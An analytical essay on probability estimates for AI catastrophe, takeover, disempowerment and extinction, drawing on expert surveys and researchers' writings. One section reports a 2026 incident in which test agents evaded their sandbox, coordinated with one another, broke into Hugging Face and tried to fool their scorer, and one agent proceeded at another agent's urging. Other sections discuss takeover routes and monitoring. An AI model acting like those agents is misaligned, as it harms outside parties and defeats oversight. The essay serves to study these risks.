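The 21.5% for "dangerous capabilities" is the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%) under business as usual, in which governments and organizations add no new AI-specific safeguards. If they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the figure is 12%.

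The 21.5% is for a category that covers AI abilities such as deception and weapons development. Saeri and colleagues explain that the harm could come through misuse, misalignment or accident, so the figure is not a probability of misaligned action. The closest the study comes to a forecast of misaligned action at this level of harm is its separate category for AI misalignment. The experts put that category's chance of catastrophic harm at 9% with practical safeguards, 8 points lower than under business as usual, so the business-as-usual figure was about 17%.

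Competitive dynamics (16.6%) and misalignment also overlap, as dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks do. Competitive dynamics covers races that lead developers to release unsafe systems, so a catastrophe caused by such a release could count under both.

The ratings can't be added to get the overall chance of catastrophe. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm and the other six more than 5%, so the sum is over 200%. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 89% or higher. It would be 21.5% if every future with a catastrophe included one from dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts for this combined probability, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated.

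There are also reasons to doubt the individual figures. The experts were specialists in AI risk without a measured forecasting record, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. Between 34 and 163 of them rated each risk. Saeri and colleagues mention forecasting tournaments with much lower probabilities, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but one tournament defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths. Some of the gap therefore comes from the threshold, though how much is unclear from these figures.

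### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them as agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. The agents got around both restrictions, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and took a limited amount of private data.

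METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the research group Redwood Research investigated the agents' behavior. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

At first the incident looked close to an accident. In late July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the models might not have regarded their actions as cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent he had studied "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI's technical report also called the actions an unintended by-product of trying to solve the tests.

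The later evidence fits misaligned action better. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognized it was outside their assigned tasks. Many had unsolvable tasks and were looking for a way to trick the automatic scorer into passing them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated because it had no permission to attack an outside company, then went ahead when another agent told it to. No person directed any of this, which rules out misuse.

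The incident also shows that aims, actions and success don't always go together. Some agents found the message board, judged the attack unethical and refused to take part. The agents that attacked gained nothing, because OpenAI's scorer never ran the check they were trying to fool.

### What the incident says about the probabilities

Before July, someone could reasonably have doubted that AI agents would soon cause serious trouble for outsiders without anyone intending it. Suppose a forecaster thought such incidents were equally likely to be rare (a 5% chance in a given year) or common (a 90% chance). One incident within the year would raise the forecaster's probability that they are common from 50% to 95%. We now know that unintended harmful action of low severity does happen.

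The incident is much weaker evidence of how often such behavior happens. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face shared discoveries and influenced one another, so they are closer to one event than to 700 independent ones. OpenAI had also turned off safeguards that it uses in its products. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, the model's tendency to attack computer infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with the standard ChatGPT instructions and software. This is the company's own measurement, but it is a good reason not to estimate a base rate for AI in public use from the incident. The Decoder reports that, according to METR, independent researchers would need access to training data to find out how often similar incidents occurred during training.

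The incident is even weaker evidence about the chance of takeover given misaligned action. Suppose the forecaster also thinks that defences are equally likely to be strong or weak, and that misaligned action leads to takeover 1% of the time if they are strong and 20% of the time if they are weak. She then puts the overall chance of takeover given misaligned action at 10.5%. A case that ends without takeover is 99% likely with strong defences and 80% likely with weak ones, so seeing one is only slight evidence that defences are strong and lowers her estimate only to 9.5%.

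Even that small reduction is justified only if the incident was a fair test of human defences against an AI trying to take over. The agents were trying to pass a test. They tried to tamper with their own records to fool the automatic scorer, but Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary of the report that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". A system seeking lasting power would have much more reason to hide from people, so its attempts could be far harder to stop.

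How OpenAI discovered the attack could support a higher or a lower estimate. One of its teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the company did not connect its agents to the break-in until July 20. But OpenAI also says that its existing system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been running on these tests. Outsiders have not confirmed this, because the investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards.

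## The outcome question: takeover, disempowerment and extinction

The agents that broke into Hugging Face gained no lasting power. If AI systems ever did gain such power, forecasters would still have to estimate what would happen to people afterwards. Forecasters use several terms for the possible outcomes, and readers often treat them as synonyms.

### Four outcomes

- **AI takeover.** AI systems come to hold decisive power over the world.
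- **Disempowerment.** Humans permanently lose the ability to steer their future.
- **Existential catastrophe.** Humanity dies out, or permanently loses most of what its future could have been worth.
- **Extinction.** No humans remain.

No outcome on the list implies the next. AI systems might take decisive power to stop a nuclear war and give it back ten years later, which would be a takeover without permanent disempowerment. Humans might permanently lose control to successors who make the future as valuable as humans would have. That would be disempowerment without an existential catastrophe, at least for someone who doesn't think humans in particular have to be in charge. An existential catastrophe could also happen without extinction, for example if billions of people lived under a permanent world dictatorship.

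The reverse implications mostly fail too. Extinction is an existential catastrophe by definition, but it doesn't require a takeover, since a cult could use an obedient AI to design a pathogen that kills everyone. Extinction might not even end human influence because, as the philosopher Adam Bales notes in *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (2024), AI systems could keep carrying out a plan that humans left behind.

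Some authors define one outcome to include another. Bales uses "takeover" only where AI systems actively seize power and thereby disempower humanity, so the probability of disempowerment given takeover is 100%. He instead asks how likely disempowerment is if AI systems gain a great deal of power.

### Bales's argument about power

Bales starts from a simple argument that he thinks fails.

1. AI systems will gain a great deal of power.
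2. Whenever one party gains power, another party loses it.
3. So humans will lose power.

The word "power" changes its meaning between the first two premises. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money, energy and technology help with almost any goal. This is *power to* do things, and one party can gain it without anyone else losing it. A researcher who cures cancer becomes rich, and the patients can do more with their lives as well. The second premise is true of illegitimate *power over* others, the ability to make people do what they otherwise wouldn't. Bales calls this domination. (A coach who directs a team with its consent and for its benefit has power over the players but doesn't dominate them.)

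Besides domination, he distinguishes two other ways humans could lose power. Incapacitation means that people can no longer build good lives, for example because they can't get food and shelter. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilization, which could happen even if people live comfortably.

A better argument must explain why AI's power *to* do things would come at human expense. One possible reason is that an AI system would find it useful to control people, since it could put them to work and stop them from shutting it down or building a rival. Bales replies that this works only if the system is strong enough to control humans, but not so strong that it has no use for their labour and nothing to fear from their resistance. Force must also work better than trade. An attack on humans invites retaliation, possibly with the help of other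 AI systems, so a system that wants human labour might do better to pay for it.

The strongest objection to Bales doesn't depend on either condition. An AI system with a goal that has no upper limit, such as making as much money as possible forever, could ruin people's lives without controlling anyone, by taking the land, energy and raw materials they depend on. Yudkowsky's well-known version is that humans are made of atoms that an AI could use for something else. Bales accepts that such an AI could do this even if humans were no threat and had nothing to offer. He replies that nobody has established that AI systems will have such goals, and he guesses that they won't.

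The objection seems right about systems that have such goals, so a forecaster's probability of disempowerment given AI power should depend heavily on how likely those goals are. But modest goals do not guarantee safety. Bales notes that many systems, each taking a little, could together strip the world of resources.

Bales ends with ten claims that matter to the case for radical disempowerment. Four concern AI goals, three concern why AI systems would succeed in gaining power, and three concern circumstances such as whether force beats trade. Giving each claim an 80% probability and multiplying them would yield 11%. But Bales says the claims don't all have to be true, and at least two of them aren't needed for the route through insatiable goals. Dropping those two raises the product to 17%, and other routes would add to that.

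### Cooperative and uncooperative takeovers

In an online exchange, Matthew Barnett asked Carlsmith to classify a future in which people grant AI systems legal rights. In this future, humans survive and thrive, but AI systems with strange goals lawfully acquire the vast majority of wealth, political power and social status.

Carlsmith proposed first-pass definitions. A *takeover* is any scenario in which AI systems end up with most of the world's power or resources, not counting AIs that descend directly from human minds, such as a digital copy of someone's brain. A takeover is *uncooperative* if the AI systems strongly violate human norms of cooperation, for instance by using violence or breaking the law. A takeover is *bad* if it is uncooperative, leads to a future of very low value, or both.

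| | Valuable future | Future of very low value |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative takeover** | Not bad | Bad |
| **Uncooperative takeover** | Bad | Bad |

Barnett's scenario belongs in the top row. Carlsmith would say that humans have been disempowered in it, but whether the takeover is bad depends on what the AI systems do with the future. If the future is valuable, the takeover was not bad and he would call the AI systems aligned, though a valuable future does not excuse a violent takeover.

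The exchange moved Carlsmith towards calling only uncooperative takeovers bad. This definition would change the top right cell to "not bad" and lower his probability of a bad takeover, but the probability of a nearly worthless future would not change.

Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* defines a narrower event, loss of control. An AI system "goes rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended. Humans lose control when rogue systems become the dominant actors on the planet, whether or not those systems coordinate. Voluntarily giving AI systems power does not count as loss of control, even if it ends badly.

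Voluntarily handing over power to AI systems can still make a later loss of control more likely. It would be much easier for AI systems to go rogue successfully if they already ran a company's computer security or a country's police. Forecasters therefore can't treat voluntary handover and misaligned takeover as independent.

Barnett expects AI systems with alien goals to have good reasons to keep cooperating. They could earn wages and spend them on those goals, while trying to take over the world might fail and get them destroyed. They would also have a reason to protect the property of people who can no longer compete, because newer AI systems will one day make them obsolete too. One reader replied that powerful systems would respect these arrangements only while it suited them. Barnett answered that people don't regularly rob the retired or invade small nations, though both are vulnerable.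 His comparison is weaker if AI systems also run the courts and the police, because the law would then protect people only as long as those systems kept enforcing it.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humans could permanently lose their influence even if AI systems never coordinate to seek power. They think economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because all three need human work to function. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

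If AI replaces human labour, both reasons weaken. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and people can spend mainly because they earn wages. A company that insists on human oversight may lose to competitors that let AI decide. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less need to keep its citizens productive or content. Each change makes the others harder to resist, since companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this.

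They describe a milder result, *relative* disempowerment, in which people remain prosperous but control an ever smaller share of the economy. For example, if the world's wealth grew a thousandfold while the human share fell from 100% to 1%, humans would be ten times richer than today but have almost no say in what the economy produces. In the more severe result, *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

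Barnett distinguishes humans who are rich but have little power from humans who are oppressed. Someone who cares mainly about how people live could regard the rich humans as very fortunate. Kulveit and colleagues would still see an enormous loss of human potential, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards goals it chose.

Critics also disagree about how likely the process is and whether its result would be bad. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* puts it at about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment, partly because people could respond to problems as they emerged. It also argues that aligned AI might make much better decisions than selfish and incompetent humans do, so refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake. *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai* argues instead that people will by default hand over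 more and more power even if researchers solve alignment, and probably won't survive for long afterwards.

Part of this disagreement is about what "aligned" means. In the optimistic essay, aligned AI systems are wiser and kinder than people, whereas in the pessimistic one they do what a particular user or developer wants. Under the second meaning, those users would still compete with each other as much as before.

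### Coups with obedient AI

A small group could use AI to take power from everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues observe that even history's worst regimes depended on human participation, and that this dependence gave people some influence and eventually brought down governments that failed to meet basic needs. A ruler whose soldiers, officials and workers were all AI systems would not depend on people in this way.

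Carlsmith gives the example of a dictator who puts an AI general in charge of the army. The general has gone rogue if it refuses to return control of the army when the dictator asks, but not if it conquers a neighbouring country as the dictator intended. Better alignment prevents the refusal but could make the conquest easier, because the general would reliably follow orders that a human officer might refuse.

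### Six cases

The table applies the four definitions to six cases. "Disputed" means informed people disagree about the answer even when they agree on what happens in the case.

| Case | Misaligned action? | AI takeover? | Disempowerment? | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI with aims that people would reject seizes power | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it lasts | Disputed |
| AI seizes power and governs as people would endorse | Disputed | Yes | Disputed | No |
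| People voluntarily hand power to AI successors they chose | No | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |
| People keep the final say but defer to faithful AI advisers | No | No | Disputed | No |
| A small group takes power with obedient AI | No (misuse) | No | Disputed | Disputed |
| People gradually lose influence, as Kulveit and colleagues describe | Not required | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |

Carlsmith gave a 95% chance that unintended disempowerment by misaligned AI would be an existential catastrophe, while the superforecasters' median was 40%. Bales adds that the loss of power might be temporary, since a system that no longer needed or feared humans might leave them alone.

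An AI that seizes power and then governs well has gone rogue under Carlsmith's definitions, and its takeover is uncooperative. His earlier *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)* describes the bad sort of takeover as flagrantly contrary to human "intentions and interests", but this takeover might violate only the intentions. He also concedes that a rogue AI could have better values than a human dictator. Whether people are disempowered depends on whether good government makes up for the loss of control. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, whom Bales cites, thinks people should avoid being in an AI's power even if it never exercises that power.

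**Handover.** People might choose to give power to successors and be unable to take it back. They could no longer steer their future, but the handover itself would have been their choice. Carlsmith doesn't count this as loss of control, and it isn't a takeover in Bales's sense because nobody seizes power. The two essays on gradual disempowerment disagree about whether the result would be a catastrophe.

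Relying heavily on AI doesn't by itself disempower anyone. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that people who have AI write all their code may simply be getting more done. But Kulveit and colleagues expect AI work to become too fast and complex for people to oversee, in which case people might have the final say only formally.

**Coup.** Bales says that a group that seized power in a coup would disempower all other humans. But his definition of disenfranchisement requires humans as a species to lose their influence, so a coup that leaves even one human dictator in power doesn't meet it. Whether a coup is an existential catastrophe depends partly on whether it is permanent. One reader of Christiano's estimates argued that an immortal dictator might rule for a thousand years and still leave humanity with a good long-run future.

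**Gradual loss** is a takeover in Carlsmith's broad sense if AI systems end up with most of the power, but Bales treats it as a separate route because the systems don't actively seize that power. Barnett questions whether prosperous humans in such a world are worse off at all, so he could agree with Kulveit and colleagues on every fact about that world and still disagree with them on the last two columns.

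Five of the six entries for disempowerment are disputed. When one question covers both extinction and permanent disempowerment, as in a survey at a 2026 summit, each respondent has to decide all five for themselves.

### Christiano's estimates from 2023

In 2023 Christiano published separate probabilities for several outcomes because people kept asking him for a single one. He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems govern the world after people have failed to build AI that shares human values or cares a lot about helping. This is close to misaligned takeover.

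- **Takeover, 22%.** AI systems built by humans take over in 15% of futures. In another 7%, those systems don't, but more advanced AI that they build does.
- **Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, 20%.** Takeover causes this in 11% of futures, and something else, such as a more destructive war, causes it in 9%. Powerful AI here means AI that makes human labour obsolete.
- **Humanity irreversibly damages its future within those ten years, 46%.** This covers the 22% for takeover, the 9% for mass death without takeover, and 15% for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia or people driving themselves crazy.

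Christiano's three headline figures can't meaningfully be added together because the events overlap. The table below rearranges the figures so that every possible future falls in exactly one cell.

| | Most humans die within ten years | Most humans survive those years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 11% | 11% | 22% |
| No takeover, but irreversible damage | 9% | 15% | 24% |
| No irreversible damage | 0% | 54% | 54% |
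| **Total** | **20%** | **80%** | **100%** |

The implied chance that a takeover kills most people is about 50%. This comes from dividing the 11% chance that a takeover happens and kills most people by the 22% chance of a takeover. Using the headline 20% chance that most people die would give 91%, which is too high because nearly half of that 20% happens without a takeover. The eventual figure could be higher than 50%, because the 11% leaves out people who die more than ten years after powerful AI arrives.

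Dividing 20% by 46% gives a 43% chance that most humans die if humanity irreversibly damages its future. This isn't the chance of extinction, since "most" means more than half. Dividing 22% by 46% gives a 48% chance that a damaged future involves a takeover. The reverse probability, that a takeover damages the future, is 100% in this table because Christiano counts every takeover as irreversible damage.

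The 7% for later takeovers is the probability that the first generation of AI doesn't take over *and* a later one does. If the first generation doesn't take over, which has a probability of 85%, the probability that a later one does is 7% divided by 85%, or a little over 8%.

Christiano said that readers should treat his numbers as having half a significant figure and that he might express the same belief as 33% one day and 66% another, so his distinctions between outcomes are more useful than the exact percentages. He thought it quite plausible that AI systems would care a small amount about people, so he expected many people to survive a takeover, though he still considered a takeover bad.

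### Extinction given takeover

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research wrote in 2026 that he sees about a 35% chance of AI takeover within ten years. He mostly agrees with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt about what would happen next. In Redwood Research's 2025 *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AI systems took over, there would be about a 25% chance of human extinction, and about 50% of the people now living would die on average.

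Together the two estimates give

0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 0.09.

This 9% is close to Hubinger's "above 10%" for extinction within a decade, but it covers a different period. Shlegeris's ten years apply to the takeover, and Greenblatt counts any extinction that the takeover causes within the following 300 years. He expects most of the deaths to come within a few years but thinks extinction could take considerably longer. The 9% therefore includes futures in which the last humans die in the 2200s. It excludes extinction from takeovers that begin after 2036 or from any other cause.

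Greenblatt and Shlegeris may also mean different things by takeover. Greenblatt's 25% applies to misaligned takeovers, while Shlegeris said only "AI takeover". If a fifth of his 35% consisted of takeovers that people would endorse, and these never caused extinction, the product would fall to 7%. Greenblatt also excludes cases where humans make an informed choice to die out or become something very different.

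His 50% is the average share of people who would die, not the probability that half of them die. If extinction means that everyone now living dies, the 25% chance of extinction accounts for half of the expected deaths. The other half must come from the remaining 75% of takeovers, in which about a third of people would die on average.

Greenblatt calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. Others have reached much higher numbers, including one reader whose estimates implied that about 89% of people would die if a takeover happened. Greenblatt thinks disagreements of this size shouldn't much change what people do. This makes sense for anyone who already considers misaligned takeover a disaster worth preventing, but the difference would matter to someone who cares mainly about whether humans survive.

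### The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Earlier forecasters often measured catastrophe by counting deaths. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people, 80 of them superforecasters, estimated various risks to humanity and tried to persuade one another. They estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years, and the chance that it would cause extinction. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* reports medians for both groups, and the table gives the superforecasters' figures more precisely.

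| By 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Extinction divided by catastrophe | 18% | 25% | 1.4 |

Any extinction that happens quickly enough also kills 10% of humanity and so counts as a catastrophe. Dividing the second row by the first gives the probability of extinction given catastrophe, but only roughly, because the figures are group medians. The experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of eight on extinction, but most of that gap came from their different forecasts of catastrophe, and they nearly agreed on how likely such a catastrophe would be to kill everyone.

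The superforecasters' estimates also depended on capability. If AGI or transformative AI arrives by 2070, they put the probability of extinction by 2100 at about 1%, more than four times their unconditional estimate in the same survey.

These numbers are now mainly of historical interest, because the forecasters made their last updates a month before ChatGPT's release. Some participants also complained of careless answers, including some from the superforecaster group.

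Death thresholds also exclude an AI takeover that leaves most people alive, a bloodless coup, and the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. LEAP's 2026 question on AI catastrophe has the same limitation because its threshold is almost the same as the tournament's. Someone who later worked on the tournament's results guessed that the organizers chose deaths because they are easier to define than a loss of control.

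Also, some of the arguments for low probabilities apply only to extinction. Participants who thought extinction unlikely pointed out that millions of people live in very remote places, and that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to reach them. This is a good reason to think extinction much less likely than takeover, but not to think takeover unlikely, because an AI could hold decisive power over the world without reaching those places.

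## Survey questions that mix aligned takeover with disempowerment

Questions that count deaths leave out any AI takeover that most people survive. Survey designers can include those takeovers by asking about "extinction or disempowerment", but "disempowerment" may also cover an aligned takeover, in which AI systems hold decisive power and use it in ways the people they displaced would endorse. Some respondents hope for such a future. If they include it in their answers, its probability becomes part of a figure that other people read as the risk of disaster.

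### Four answers to one question

Suppose a survey asks how likely humans are to die out or permanently lose power because of AI. The table gives four respondents' probabilities for a misaligned takeover and for a welcome handover, in which people deliberately give power to AI systems and stay glad they did. The numbers are invented, and the two events don't overlap.

| Respondent | Misaligned takeover | Welcome handover | Counts the handover as losing power? | Answer |
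|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 0% | No | 25% |
| B | 5% | 20% | Yes | 25% |
| C | 15% | 30% | No | 15% |
| D | 15% | 30% | Yes | 45% |

A and B give the same answer, although A thinks a misaligned takeover is five times as likely as B does. C and D agree on how likely each outcome is, but their answers differ by a factor of three.

In a group of people who all hold the same beliefs, the average answer is

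P(misaligned takeover) + s × P(welcome handover),

where s is the share of the group that counts handovers. An average of 25% could mean a 25% chance of misaligned takeover with nobody counting handovers. It could equally mean a 10% chance of misaligned takeover and a 30% chance of a welcome handover, with half the group counting it.

The median can be even less stable. If 59 people all held the beliefs of C and D, and 30 of them left handovers out, the median answer would be 15%. If just one of those 30 included them instead, the median would rise to 45%.

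The answer to a mixed question can also become more alarming when the danger falls. Suppose researchers make a breakthrough in alignment, and D lowers their estimate of the chance of misaligned takeover from 15% to 5%. Because AI systems now seem more trustworthy, D also raises their estimate of the chance of a welcome handover from 30% to 50%. D's answer to the mixed question then rises from 45% to 55%.

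### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration on AI risk, in which people who disagreed worked together to find out why. The institute published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. The eleven people in the "concerned" group were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by people in the effective altruism community. The "skeptical" group had nine superforecasters and two specialists.

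Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The participants' main task was to find cruxes, which are questions that would mostly be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk through 2100.

The two groups hardly converged. The concerned group's median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organization would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage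 points to about 21.5.

The skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI will outperform human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed more about what would happen afterwards, so the definitions of the outcomes were especially important.

Rosenberg and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse qualified if it began before 2100 and kept either the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years.

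Participants also gave the year, if any, by which they expected to agree that AI had "displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future". To count as displacement, the gap in power between AI and humans had to be at least as large as the gap between humans and other species in 2023. The median year was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the skeptics.

The 405-year gap shows that the groups expected very different futures, but not how good or bad they expected those futures to be. Rosenberg and colleagues noted that not every participant would see displacement as negative. In its summary, the Forecasting Research Institute added that its definition of AI takeover might not match people's intuitions about which futures are good.

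### Greenblatt's objection

When the institute published the results, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research questioned both definitions in an online discussion. He asked whether displacement covered people who defer to AI advisers that faithfully represent their interests, gradually enhance themselves until they become AIs, or carefully choose aligned AI successors. A member of the project team agreed that the wording allowed for willing deference to AI and was ambiguous about humans merging with it. The team had added the question because some participants cared more about takeover than about mass death, but found takeover hard to define.

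Greenblatt objected that the catastrophe question covered too little. He estimated that it captured only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI takeover. He thought a takeover would probably come with a rapidly growing economy, and that whoever held power would keep some humans alive. He gave several examples that wouldn't meet the question's definition.

- AI systems violently seize power and kill billions of people, but leave many survivors. They later give humans a tiny fraction of their resources, perhaps a billionth, which is still enough to support an enormous population.
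- AI systems gain control of an AI laboratory, form a partnership with a powerful country and gradually come to dominate it. By the time they no longer need human allies, they have no reason to kill anyone.
- AI systems gain legal rights and peacefully earn most of the world's wealth.
- AI systems keep humans alive for purposes of their own and force them to do things they never agreed to.

He acknowledged that people might disagree about how bad the second and third examples are, since everyone alive at the time could still live comfortably. He counted them as existential catastrophes because humanity would lose most of what it could have achieved in the long run.

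The institute's team first wanted a broader definition, closer to the philosopher Toby Ord's account of existential catastrophe, which includes a permanent dystopia and the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. They chose the narrow one because, after several interviews with experts, they still had no satisfactory way to decide whether either had happened. Their advisers on the concerned side also thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk.

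The team had also asked about a less extreme outcome, the death of more than 60% of humans within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned group's median was 32% and the skeptics' was 1%, a ratio of 32, compared with about 170 on the original question. The definition therefore accounted for part of the gap, but a large disagreement remained. Because this question still counted deaths, it could cover Greenblatt's first example if enough people died, but not the other three.

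His estimate of a quarter probably doesn't apply to the concerned group as a whole. If it did, their 20% would imply an 80% chance of existential catastrophe from AI takeover, and their initial 25% would have implied certainty. Greenblatt noticed that the group seemed to disagree with him.

If the concerned group's median of 2045 means even odds of displacement by then, and at most 20% of futures contain a catastrophe by 2100, then displacement happens without a catastrophe in at least 30% of futures, treating the group's medians as one person's beliefs. In some of those futures, people might be content to follow good advice from AI. In others, AI systems might have killed two billion people and taken everything from the survivors, since the survey questions count both outcomes as displacement and neither as a catastrophe.

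Greenblatt suggested asking whether the AI systems in control could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. That question tests only power, so it would still count benevolent systems. He therefore also required that either nobody intended these systems to be humanity's successors, or the people who appointed them would later think it would have been much better if the systems had been better aligned or humans had kept control.

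The second condition excludes welcome handovers. Neither of the institute's questions both excluded these and counted bloodless takeovers. But the condition depends heavily on the views of whoever put the AI in charge. If a dictator appointed an AI and was happy with it, the takeover wouldn't count, even if his subjects objected. Greenblatt regretted that the definition had to be so complex, and the team said it would consider his suggestions for future projects.

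The institute also asked about a wider set of harms over the next thousand years: extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the human population through misaligned AI, and a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10 because of misalignment, accidents or misuse. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that at least one would happen, and the skeptics gave 30%. These estimates are much closer than the earlier 20% and 0.12%, but the horizon and the list of harms both changed, so the figures don't show how much each change contributed. Although the question is broad, it doesn't count a happy handover, because every outcome on the list is bad for people. Its weakness is that it also leaves out a future in which humans are numerous, satisfied and permanently powerless, which some people would consider a catastrophe.

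### The 2026 summit survey

In February 2026, attendees of the Summit on Existential Security estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The summit is an invitation-only meeting of people who work on existential risk and AI safety, and its organizers published the answers of the 59 attendees who agreed to share them. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and the middle half lay between 14% and 50%.

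Respondents' comments show that they were answering different questions.

- One did not count a future as disempowerment if considered human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they exist today were gone.
- Another counted only futures in which humanity loses control *and* few or none of its values survive. This person explicitly left out deliberately empowering AI successors that keep many human values.
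- A third put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, "which may not in itself mean that the future will be bad".
- A fourth found the term hard to define and asked how far most people control what they do with their time even today.

The first two people read the question roughly as C does in the invented example, and the third read it as D does. The organizers did not ask everyone which reading they had used, so nobody can correct the 25% for the difference. That figure could be close to the group's probability of misaligned takeover plus extinction, or could include a large share of futures that some respondents would welcome.

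The ambiguity matters less for anyone who thinks handovers would almost always go badly, because welcome handovers would then be too rare to affect their answer much under either reading. One respondent, for example, expected that giving up control would probably end badly whatever alignment methods people used.

Human coups are another source of uncertainty. Many respondents evidently took this danger seriously, since 43 of the 59 wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to take over, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. But people disagree about whether a coup counts as human disempowerment, so two respondents equally worried about coups could give different answers.

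The sample also limits what can be concluded from the 25% figure. Most people who work on existential risk have already decided that it is high enough to devote their careers to. One commenter thought the guests were heavily selected for a particular set of views and guessed that they represented about 30% of the thinking in the field. The commenter also noted that widely read memos at the summit had promoted human takeover as a priority. An organizer agreed about the selection but thought the memos had less influence, since many attendees had probably completed the survey before reading them.

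Better wording would not make these 59 people representative, and even a representative sample would have produced a mixture if respondents had read the question in these different ways.

### The AI Impacts surveys

The most widely quoted question of this kind is about the chance of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has run four surveys of AI researchers, led by Katja Grace.

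"Similarly" compares disempowerment to extinction, which should discourage respondents from counting pleasant futures. But "severe" could describe either how bad the result is for people or how completely they lose power. A welcome handover that is total and irreversible would count only in the second sense.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered. Each respondent received one of three versions of the question, chosen at random. The table shows the mean and median answers, along with the 2022 results for the two versions that AI Impacts had used before.

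| Cause of extinction or similar disempowerment | 2022 mean | 2022 median | 2023 mean | 2023 median | People asked in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% | 5% | 1,321 |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% | 10% | 661 |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | not asked | not asked | 14.4% | 5% | 655 |

Researchers gave the event in the second row a higher mean probability than the event in the first, and twice the median, even though it can't be more probable. If humans' inability to control AI causes their extinction, then AI advances have caused it too, so the second event is a case of the first.

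Each researcher saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves. The difference is also unlikely to be due to chance in who received which version. The 2023 means differ by 3.2 points, about 2.7 times the standard error of that difference, and the 2022 results differ in the same direction.

One possible explanation is that mentioning loss of control makes a catastrophe easier to imagine. The general wording leaves respondents to think of a cause themselves, and some may not have thought of this one. Or some respondents may have read the second version as a conditional question and estimated the chance of extinction *if* humans can't control AI. Someone who sees a 40% chance that people will be unable to control AI, and a 25% chance of extinction in that case, should answer 10%, but with this misreading would answer 25%.

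The result is also weak evidence about whether researchers counted welcome handovers of control under the general wording. The second version seems to exclude handovers, since choosing to give up control differs from being unable to keep it. If many researchers had counted them under the general wording, answers to it should have been higher than answers to the second version. They were lower, so either few researchers counted handovers or mentioning control raised answers to the second version by enough to outweigh them.

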